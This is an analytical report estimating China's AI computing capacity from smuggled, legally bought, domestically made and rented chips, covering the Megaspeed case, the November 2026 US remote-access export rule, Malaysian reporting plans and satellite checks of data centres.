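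Epoch AI also publishes quarterly figures, but these add no evidence about when the chips were smuggled. For 2024, it divided its annual estimate in proportion to H100 production one quarter earlier. The rise from 18 per cent of the year's total in the first quarter to 33 per cent in the fourth comes from that method.

### Three estimates with shared inputs

Two earlier estimates are lower than Epoch AI's but fall within its interval. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute, estimated smuggling in 2024. ChinaTalk's estimate covers 2024 and 2025. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, and uses Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figures into H100e.

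| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years, H100e | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

For 2024, ChinaTalk uses the CNAS estimate of about 140,000 chips and counts each as one H100e. But a third of the chips in the CNAS model were older A100s, which count as only about 0.3 H100e each. With that mix, the total is 103,000 H100e, so ChinaTalk's figure is about a third too high if the mix is right. ChinaTalk argues that smugglers would mostly choose the best chips available, and Epoch AI also assumes a smaller share of A100s than CNAS did.

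The agreement among the three estimates is weak confirmation, because the later studies reuse inputs from the earlier ones. ChinaTalk built its 2025 model on the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI took its number of vendors for 2024 and its usual range of sales per vendor from CNAS. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both used the Supermicro charges and the *Financial Times* report. If the typical vendor sells half as many chips as CNAS assumed, all three estimates are too high.

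Their intervals are also so wide that disagreement would be surprising. The top of the CNAS interval for 2024 is about 45 times the bottom, so an analyst with very different views about smuggling could still give an estimate inside it.

The $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian customs records is more independent, since it doesn't rely on any list of cases or dealers. The gap would correspond to about 190,000 H100e if the servers held Blackwells, roughly twice as many as if they held H100s. If smuggling caused most of the gap, that one route would account for a large part of Epoch AI's minimum of 290,000.

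### Cases since April 2026

American authorities have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The new cases are mostly small compared with the Supermicro case. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* describes the arrest of a Californian man accused of smuggling more than $300 million of Nvidia chips. At Nvidia's prices, that would be about 12,000 H100e if the chips were H100s, or 19,000 if they were Blackwells. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August over 74 servers, which would hold about 1,500 H100e if each contained eight Blackwells.

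C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That is enough to buy about 500 H100s, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. The size of the other cases makes it much more likely that shipping records naming the chips capture only a tiny part of the trade than that the estimates are far too high.

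Weight is a poor argument against the estimates of smuggled chips, though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that AI servers are too big and heavy to smuggle in large numbers. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 466,000 chips. If they travelled in eight-chip servers of 130 kilograms each, they would weigh about 7,600 tonnes, which is not much freight for two years.

At least one of the heaviest machines has reached China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg used a serial number in a lender's filing to identify a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, weighing over 1,500 kilograms, in a Shanghai data centre. The rack adds only about 180 H100e to the count, but most of the diversion cases lack such direct evidence that the chips arrived.

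### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is the hardest case on Epoch AI's list. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). More than half were Blackwells. Nvidia's inspectors catalogued about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI subtracts this count from the import total to get its figure of 50,000 chips.

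| Claim | Evidence as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips | Customs data that Bloomberg analysed |
| About 86,000 were at its sites | Nvidia's own count |
| About 50,000 were missing | The difference between those two figures; Nvidia disputes that any were missing |
| The missing chips went to China | Suspicion only; Megaspeed denies it, and no court has ruled on it |

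Some of the missing chips may have been waiting for installation. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that 17,544 of the chips arrived in Malaysia in November 2025. If they are part of the 136,000 and arrived after Nvidia's inspectors visited, they account for about a third of the gap. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had since checked more warehouses holding the hardware, but it didn't say how many chips it found.

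Other evidence casts doubt on Nvidia's checks. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Bloomberg also found that the figure Nvidia gave American officials for Megaspeed's chip purchases through other hardware companies was 50,000 too low. That may explain how Nvidia could report that nothing was missing. If its inspectors had a list of 86,000 chips instead of 136,000, they could have found every one and still missed 50,000. An on-site count can also be wrong if the people being inspected are dishonest. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors accuse Sun of deceiving an American official about servers that had already gone to China.

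Nvidia says it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Korea JoongAng Daily, citing the *New York Times*, reports that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware reached a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia between October 2025 and February 2026. This total probably includes most of the November imports that Bloomberg found, so adding the two would count those imports twice. Nvidia says the Commerce Department allowed it to send parts and replacements. The shipments don't show that anything reached China.

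Reuters found contracts worth even more, $13.3 billion, in Megaspeed's internal records. Some were with a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters* explains that the records cover loans, advance payments and data-centre agreements as well as equipment orders, and that they don't show that any hardware reached China. Dividing $13.3 billion by the price of a chip therefore wouldn't give a meaningful estimate of how many chips were smuggled.

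The American government confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed in November 2026 without announcing any charges. A week later BIS put the company and six others on its Entity List, which means that exporters need a licence to supply them and should expect a refusal. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not find that any had occurred. Bloomberg traced smuggled servers to a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed, but those servers had gone through Aperia, so they don't show that Megaspeed diverted chips either.

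The diversion estimate depends heavily on whether the missing Megaspeed chips went to China. With a detection rate of 25 per cent and the same discounts for the other cases, the total is about 430,000 H100e if none did and 780,000 if all did. Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to count its chips. A published count that matched serial numbers to import records would remove more uncertainty than resolving any other case on the list.

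## Chinese use of chips rented in other countries

A full count of Megaspeed's chips could show whether any were missing, but not who was using the rest. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Alibaba would not appear in customs records or Nvidia's accounts.

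Even a perfect count of the chips inside China would understate what Chinese firms use. If China held two million H100e and its firms rented another 670,000 abroad, the count would miss about a quarter of the 2.67 million that the firms could use. Cloud companies know how much they rent to Chinese customers, but they don't publish the figure. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, knows of none that shares it with the American government.

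### What Chinese firms could rent

King sets an upper limit by taking all the chips that the main American sellers sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracting those that a Chinese customer couldn't have rented.

| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| Chips sold by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| Remove chips set aside for the leading American AI developers | 11 million |
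| Sort through Nvidia's smaller customers | 9 million |

The first subtraction removes buyers such as Meta, the only one of the largest American data-centre owners that Epoch AI doesn't treat as a major cloud company. For the second subtraction, King counts developers' data centres that opened as late as May 2026, because chips sold at the end of 2025 could take three to six months to test and put into service. The last step deals with Epoch AI's "Other" category, which covers all Nvidia's customers except the biggest cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave.

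Nine million H100e is a very high upper limit on what Chinese firms could rent. They could reach it only if the cloud companies had no other customers. Epoch AI also points out that these companies rent out only part of what they own. If the 9 million includes chips that Google or Microsoft needs for its own products, the limit should be lower.

### What they did rent

King's lower figure, about 670,000 H100e, comes from reports of what Chinese firms actually rent. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, describes one deal in which the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so the deal covered about 34,000 H100e. The institute also says that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East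 Asia, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's planned capacity for five to seven years.

The Tencent deal also shows why analysts can't treat rental contracts like chip sales. It works out to $80,000 per chip, about twice what Nvidia receives for a B200, because the rent also covers electricity, the building and the owner's profit. Dividing $1.2 billion by a chip price of $37,000 would give 32,000 chips, more than double the real number.

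King thinks the true total is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. It could easily be higher, because the total leaves out deals that weren't publicised and King doesn't adjust for them, as analysts of smuggling do by using a detection rate. The adjustment should be smaller here, since the companies believed the trade was legal and had no need to hide it. Some reported deals may also be for chips that the owner hasn't installed yet, which would make the total too high as an estimate of current capacity. According to King, ChinaTalk simulated the same quantity and got about a million H100e. The two estimates are much closer to each other than to the ceiling, though they probably rely on some of the same press reports.

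How much rented chips increase China's computing capacity in percentage terms depends on the estimate of its capacity without them. King says rentals could be raising it by more than 60 per cent, which implies a starting point of about 1.1 million H100e. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own 5 per cent of leading compute, which excludes smuggled chips. With smuggled chips included, Epoch AI's figures imply about two million H100e, and the same rentals would add only a third.

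### The American rule of November 2026

When King and Carnegie Endowment wrote in May 2026, Chinese firms could rent chips that American law stopped them from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed that on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

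The rule sets the threshold at 12 million "aggregate TPP", which means the combined TPP of all the chips that a data centre makes available to these companies. The National Law Review (2026) gives the TPP of an H100 as 15,832 and that of a B200 as 36,000:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s
- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = about 333 B200s

The rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is usually given as 750 H100s, which rounds each H100 to 16,000 TPP. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold, so the rule would apply to a deal of that size.

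Many small rentals would be harder to catch. Data centres count as one if they are "linked", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains as sharing resources, balancing work and copying data between sites as a single whole. An operator with 20 unconnected sites could offer Chinese customers 750 H100s at each, 15,000 in all, without reaching the threshold at any of them. Those chips would be awkward for training one large model, but they could still run models for users.

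An exporter must also be able to show BIS the data centre's own checks on the companies that rent from it, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. Renting through a middleman doesn't avoid the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for a restricted company.

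The rule can apply to chips that arrived years ago. A data centre that starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies needs permission for the change of use. One that was already doing so must get a licence by mid-February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case, so Chinese firms may keep some of the computing power they rent.

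Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show each user, don't need a licence because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app relies on recommendations. According to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the exemption comes with reporting duties and doesn't cover systems that include generative models. But the same chips can run either kind of software, so BIS will depend on the operator to say which kind is running.

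A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS says these countries pose a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can receive chips there without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight says chips going to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, with an exception for some approved companies.

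The National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has never been exported. This gap could be large. Epoch AI puts the American share of new compute at 72 per cent. If that share also holds for rentable chips, about 6.5 million of King's 9 million H100e would be in the United States. The real number is probably lower, because King's figure excludes American developers' chips, and those developers keep much of their capacity domestically.

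### What the American government will learn

The rule gives BIS several kinds of information that customs statistics and Nvidia's accounts lack.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Licence applications from data centres | Computing power for Chinese companies | Rentals below the threshold or inside the United States |
| Exporters' customer checks | Who owns the data centre's customers | Owners that the data centre failed to identify |
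| Monthly reports on the five countries | The parties, the number of chips and their processing performance | Who rents the chips later |

The monthly reports should be the most complete of the three. With these reports and the licences that other buyers need, almost every legal shipment of advanced chips to Malaysia will now leave a record of how many chips it contained. BIS analysts will no longer have to guess how much of a customs total is AI servers. Analysts outside the government will be able to use this data only if BIS publishes totals from it.

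The applications may reveal less than expected, because a data centre can avoid applying by dropping its Chinese customers before the deadline. Operators also have a reason not to disclose past rentals, because BIS now claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence when Chinese companies were the main users of a data centre. The National Law Review describes this as a 50 per cent test, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier rentals "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, an operator that reports its existing Chinese business could be giving the agency evidence of an old violation.

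Some operators may have stayed just below that threshold. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of new business. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), even willing suppliers may struggle to collect the information because existing contracts don't always entitle them to it.

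### Malaysia's own count

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that a planned law would also require data centres there to report their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. By then, 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects had begun operating. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the law would also let the government monitor how data centres use high-performance chips. The government doesn't expect to bring its data-centre bill to Parliament until 2027.

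Counting GPUs directly would avoid having to convert customs values into chip numbers. But Johari hasn't said whether operators must name the models, and without model names the count wouldn't show how fast the chips are. An import count also needs regular correction for re-exports. Johari said that some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported GPUs and later re-exported them.

Electricity figures can't fill these gaps. Tom's Hardware, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips at a site from power consumption alone. Reserved power is an even worse guide. Johari gave the example of a data centre that reserves 100 megawatts but uses 50, so an analyst relying on the reserved figure would assume twice the real load.

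The Malaysian government knows little about who uses the chips. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), Johari says that his ministry has no details yet about operators' customers in China but will collect customer information under the new duty. The duty will cover only GPUs subject to American export controls. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, adds that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Many operators run "colocation" sites, where they provide the building and power and tenants install their own machines. Such an operator could honestly report every GPU on its site without knowing that the tenant rents them to a company in Beijing.

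### Moving the money to Chinese chips

The new rule may also push Chinese firms towards domestic chips, which don't appear in foreign sellers' sales data. In December 2026 Reuters, citing four unnamed people familiar with the plans, reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, The Straits Times). Tencent was considering moving as much as half of its budget. The companies hadn't settled the amounts because they were waiting to see how strictly the United States would enforce the rule.

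One of the sources said Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, which Mint's *China's AI race* (2026) converts to $4.2 billion. Half of that, $2.1 billion, would have rented about 26,000 B200s, or 60,000 H100e, at the Japanese deal's price of $80,000 per chip. If Tencent gives up the chips, another customer can rent them, so only the estimate of what China uses should fall.

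An analyst shouldn't automatically add 60,000 H100e to China's domestic chips in return. The sources said Chinese chipmakers couldn't keep up with demand, and Huawei's output depends more on its supply of memory than on its orders. Extra money from Tencent may mostly change which Chinese company gets the chips, or raise their price.

The first effects of the rule suggest that some developers relied heavily on rented chips. Reuters reported that the developer Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next main model. Moonshot AI, another developer, warned that losing access to overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. If release times depended only on computing power, Moonshot would have been getting about half of its computing power from abroad. This estimate is very rough, since a company hurt by the rule has a reason to stress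 the damage, but it is one of the few clues to how much a particular Chinese developer rented.

The redirected money will be easier to follow if it goes to publicly traded chip companies, which have to publish accounts. These include Enflame, which Tencent backs and may buy more from, and Cambricon, which supplies ByteDance. But Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head, its own chip unit, and ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself. Those chips may never be sold to an outside customer, in which case analysts would have no separate revenue figure to divide by a price. Money that goes to Huawei, which is likely to remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier in 2027, will be just as hard to follow.

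## Adding the channels together and checking the total

Adding legal purchases, domestic chips, smuggled chips and rentals gives an estimate of all the computing power Chinese firms can use. Most published estimates are for the end of 2025, so a total is easiest to calculate for that date.

### The total at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's study of smuggling can be used to estimate a total for the chips in China. According to Epoch AI, the alleged smuggling cases come to almost 300,000 H100e, about a quarter of what China bought legally or made at home. Legal purchases and domestic production therefore provided about 1.2 million H100e. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 H100e for smuggling gives a total of nearly 1.9 million.

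ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data on legal purchases and Huawei's chips, so its figures show what makes up the 1.2 million. They also include chips from nine smaller Chinese chipmakers and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

| H100e, end of 2025 | Epoch AI | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 460,000 | 460,000 |
| Huawei's chips | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Other Chinese chips | Not included | 204,000 |
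| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 452,000 |
| Total in China | 1.82 million | 1.82 million |
| Rented abroad | Not included | 1.03 million |
| Total that Chinese firms can use | No estimate | 2.84 million |

The two totals for chips in China match by coincidence. ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling is 208,000 H100e lower than Epoch AI's, and its figure for the smaller Chinese chipmakers makes up almost exactly that difference. Both totals use the same data for legal purchases and Huawei's chips, so the match is very weak evidence that either is right.

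A more complete count that includes ChinaTalk's figure for the smaller chipmakers and Epoch AI's newer estimate of smuggling gives about two million H100e in China. Adding rentals would bring the total to 2.7 million with King's estimate of 670,000 H100e, or to just over three million with ChinaTalk's.

Such a total could count some chips twice. The missing Megaspeed chips, about 111,000 H100e, count as smuggled if they reached China and as rented if they stayed in Malaysia and served Chinese customers. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate includes some of them, and an estimate of rentals in Malaysia may include the same chips.

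Smuggling alone makes the total very uncertain. If the smuggling estimate varies across Epoch AI's 90% interval and its other figures stay the same, China's total could range from 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100e. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of the total.

ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e for its total, including rentals. These limits are almost exactly the sums of the low ends and the high ends of its four intervals. The truth would lie near either limit only if all four estimates were far too high or far too low. If their errors are independent, a rough calculation (adding the squares of the errors and taking the square root) gives about 2.2 million to 4 million. However, ChinaTalk's interval may not be too wide, because analysts tend to underestimate their errors.

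Neither total subtracts chips that have failed, which leads to an overestimate. Epoch AI's data on Nvidia starts in 2022, so it may omit A100s that Chinese customers bought in 2020 and 2021. Omitting them would lead to an underestimate, but these older chips would add little in H100e.

ChinaTalk checked its total with a different method. One analyst counted the supply of chips, while another estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its AI models. They compared results only after finishing, and both had reached roughly 2.8 million H100e. This is stronger evidence than a match between two counts based on the same sales data, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only "within an order of magnitude", so the two estimates could easily have matched by chance.

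The Chinese government has its own figure. A reader of ChinaTalk's article linked to an official speech that reportedly put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second, so the bit length matters a great deal:

- If the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic: 1.59 million ÷ 1 petaflop per H100 = about 1.6 million H100e
- If it is for 8-bit arithmetic: 1.59 million ÷ 2 petaflops per H100 = about 800,000 H100e

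The higher result is close to the outside estimates of chips in China, and the lower one is less than half of those estimates. Before using the speech to correct an estimate, an analyst would need to know the bit length and whether officials counted privately owned and smuggled chips.

### Five per cent or ten per cent of the world's capacity

Epoch AI put the Chinese share of the world's leading AI compute at just over 5 per cent in April 2026 and at about 10 per cent in October. The figures differ because they measure different things, not because China's share doubled. The April figure is what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, while the October figure is an estimate, based on customs and production data, of where chips supplied since 2022 ended up.

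Coverage could account for the whole difference. The world's stock at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e:

- Legal purchases and Huawei's chips: 1.16 million ÷ 20 million = about 6%
- With smuggled chips: 1.82 million ÷ 20 million = about 9%
- With the smaller Chinese chipmakers as well: 2.02 million ÷ 20.2 million = 10%

Only the last step raises the world total, because Nvidia's sales already include the smuggled chips.

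The later date complicates this explanation. The October estimate uses customs data up to June 2026, and Epoch AI has found that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world's stock would have reached about 32 million H100e by June. To hold 10 per cent of it, or 3.2 million, China would have had to add more than a million H100e in six months, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 880,000 in all of 2026.

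Some of the extra capacity could have come from legal H200 imports or from more smuggling than Epoch AI's median estimate. The customs method may also count some ordinary servers as AI servers. The 10 per cent figure is rounded, so the excess could be a few hundred thousand H100e smaller, but it is too large to come from rounding alone.

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e is about 14 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That share includes rented chips, which belong to companies outside China.

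### Did Nvidia still have a third of the Chinese market?

Estimates of Chinese purchases disagree most for the first half of 2026. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero, a figure that also appears in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. TrendForce had forecast that all foreign suppliers together would have about 10 per cent of the market in 2026. But the market research firm IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China between January and June, or 34 per cent of the market, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

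IDC didn't specify which Nvidia models it had counted or whether it had included smuggled chips. It reported that Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44 per cent from a year earlier, so it must have counted about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025. Nvidia's accounts and Epoch AI's price estimates suggest that Chinese customers bought only about 500,000 H20s in that period, nearly all before the April restrictions. The remaining 700,000 or so must have been other Nvidia models or H20s that Nvidia had sold earlier.

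IDC's count of Nvidia chips fell by about 530,000 between the two half-years, close to the number of H20s that were no longer on sale. That would make sense if IDC counts about 700,000 other Nvidia chips every half-year. Huang's figure of zero and IDC's 34 per cent could then both be correct, since Huang would be talking about advanced data-centre chips and IDC would be counting a much wider range of products.

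| Possible explanation | How much it could explain | Evidence that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker Nvidia models | All 678,000 chips | A breakdown by model, or the average price |
| Chips already in China | All of them, but only if 45% of the H20s sold by April 2025 had remained unused | Server makers' stock records |
| Smuggled chips | Probably less than half; Epoch AI's median for all of 2025 is 280,000 | The number of B200s and B300s in the count |
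| Chips rented abroad | Some; a million H100e equals about 400,000 B200s, built up over several years | IDC's definition of a shipment "in China" |
| Errors in IDC's method | Unknown | Chinese chipmakers' own sales figures |

Weaker models are the most likely explanation. China still lets companies import, with approval, Nvidia chips that comply with American rules, and buyers may use some workstation or graphics cards to run AI models. At an assumed $5,000 each, 700,000 cards would cost $3.5 billion. That is well below the roughly $15 billion that Nvidia earned from customers based in China in the year to January 2026, excluding the H20 sales it reported. If all the cards had been B200s at $37,000 each, buyers would have spent about $25 billion in six months.

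The 600,000 H200s that Reuters found waiting in Hong Kong are another possible explanation. If they had arrived by June and IDC treated Hong Kong as part of China, they would account for most of the 678,000. But they can't explain why IDC also counted far more Nvidia chips a year earlier than H20 sales would suggest, because the United States hadn't yet allowed H200 sales to China.

IDC's figures for Chinese companies make a large error in its method less likely. IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2025, already above the US Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 for the whole year. That count fits much better with Patel and colleagues' estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. IDC's count of 572,000 for the first half of 2026 also fits Epoch AI's forecast of 1.5 million for the year, if Huawei's output rises sharply in the second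 half.

Cambricon can provide a better test. IDC put its market share at 5 per cent, or about 100,000 chips in six months, and the company publishes the number of chips it sells each year. If its annual report for 2026 shows sales far below IDC's figures, analysts would have reason to doubt the Nvidia count as well. If the figures agree, analysts still would not know which Nvidia products IDC includes.

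### A third of the chips, but how much capacity?

Even if everyone accepted the count of 678,000, it wouldn't show how much computing capacity China had gained. Huawei's 572,000 chips would add about 340,000 H100e at the average speed Epoch AI expects for Huawei's 2026 output. The remaining 758,000 chips in IDC's count would add about 130,000 H100e if they were as fast, on average, as the smaller Chinese makers' chips in ChinaTalk's estimate. The next table combines the total, about 470,000 H100e, with three assumptions about Nvidia's chips.

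| If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were | Capacity from Nvidia | Nvidia's share of new capacity |
|---|---|---|
| H20s | 100,000 H100e | 18% |
| H200s | 680,000 H100e | 59% |
| B200s | 1.7 million H100e | 78% |

The same 34 per cent of units could therefore represent less than a fifth of China's new capacity or more than three-quarters of it. Cards weaker than the H20 would make Nvidia's share even smaller.

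Some Chinese companies sell large numbers of slow chips. ChinaTalk estimates that T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, had sold 470,000 by the end of 2025, with a combined capacity of only about 70,000 H100e. The 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites, mostly Blackwells, have a combined capacity of 111,000 H100e. Worldwide, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts Nvidia at about half of all units but over 66 per cent of capacity at the end of 2025.

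### Looking for the buildings

Satellite images can check an estimate without using any sales data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them for independent verification because permits and company announcements aren't reliable enough alone. Satellite images have already cast doubt on the American company xAI's claim that its Colossus 2 data centre was a one-gigawatt site, suggesting that it had only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

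Cooling is useful evidence because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Analysts can count the cooling units on or beside a building, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work out how many chips the building could run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses this approach for a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and puts its capacity at 81,000 H100e as of August 2026, with 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment.

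Satellite images can also show when a building starts operating. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for the coloured streaks left by spinning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside. It concluded that one building was operating by June 2025, another by May 2026 and a third by August. For a fourth, it used a local government notice that construction had passed its completion filing in September, then allowed three months for Huawei to install the servers.

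A full building may still contain empty racks. Horinger's planned Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 chips, but Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will fill only 76 per cent of the space, the reported occupancy rate for the area. It also assumes that the chips will be Ascend 950DTs, which have about half the rated speed of an H100:

- 100,000 × 0.76 × 0.5 = 38,000 H100e

An analyst who took the announced number of chips at face value would get 50,000 H100e, about a third more.

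In a November 2026 study, Epoch AI put Horinger's capacity at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. The American site has probably grown since then. Epoch AI now lists it at 1,475,000 H100e, which would make Horinger about 5.5 per cent as large, though the gap in electricity is much smaller.

| Site | Power for computing | Capacity | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
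| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,180 |
| VNET site, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 H100e | 560 |
| Huawei site, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |

Huawei's chips need much more electricity than Colossus 2's for the same rated speed. An analyst who knew Horinger's power supply but assumed it used the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate 200,000 H100e, about two and a half times Epoch AI's figure. Power supply is therefore a useful check only when the analyst has a good idea of which chips the site uses. Actual electricity use is even harder to interpret, because data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch AI.

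Images of the site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, don't show who owns or uses the chips, or which chips they are. The data-centre company VNET runs the site, but Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance as only the "speculative" owner and user of the chips. Epoch AI also assumes that the chips are Ascend 910Cs. If they were instead Nvidia chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the same power supply could support 260,000 H100e, more than double the estimate.

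Procurement notices can supply the missing details when a buyer names the chip model and quantity it wants. ChinaTalk used tender documents to help estimate how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. But a tender records only what the buyer asked for. The supplier may deliver late or substitute another chip, and a private company such as ByteDance can buy chips without publishing a tender.

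### How many of China's chips appear in lists of sites

At the end of 2025, the Ulanqab site held about 123,000 H100e and Horinger about 19,000. If Epoch AI is right that both use Ascends, they contained about a fifth of the 700,000 H100e that Huawei had produced by then. The rest must have been at other sites or not yet delivered. Together the two sites held only about 7 per cent of China's estimated two million H100e.

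Lists of data centres have gaps in other countries too. Epoch AI's list covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. If the chips at every site were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the sites would hold about 19 million H100e, probably less than half the world's stock in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* likewise says the list covers a minority of the world's AI compute.

Earlier, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, used a dataset of individual AI supercomputers to compare countries. The Federal Reserve used Epoch AI's cluster data to compare existing systems but left China out of its chart of planned ones because it had too little information. A reader could easily mistake that omission for a lack of Chinese plans.

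Adding up known sites gives a low minimum for China's capacity. We can use this total to show that an estimate is too small, but not that one is too large, because any chips missing from the total may be in hundreds of smaller data centres that nobody has examined.

### From installed chips to useful work

Sales data also counts chips before anyone has installed them, so some of the chips in China may not yet be in use. If the world's stock grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and installation takes three months, about a fifth of all delivered capacity is waiting to be installed at any time.

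Even after chips are installed, demand may be too low to keep them busy. Many new AI data centres in China stood idle in 2024, but their chips count the same in sales data as chips in a fully used site. Applying Horinger's 76 per cent occupancy rate to China's two million H100e would not correct for this, because empty racks contain no chips and so were never part of a total built from sales.

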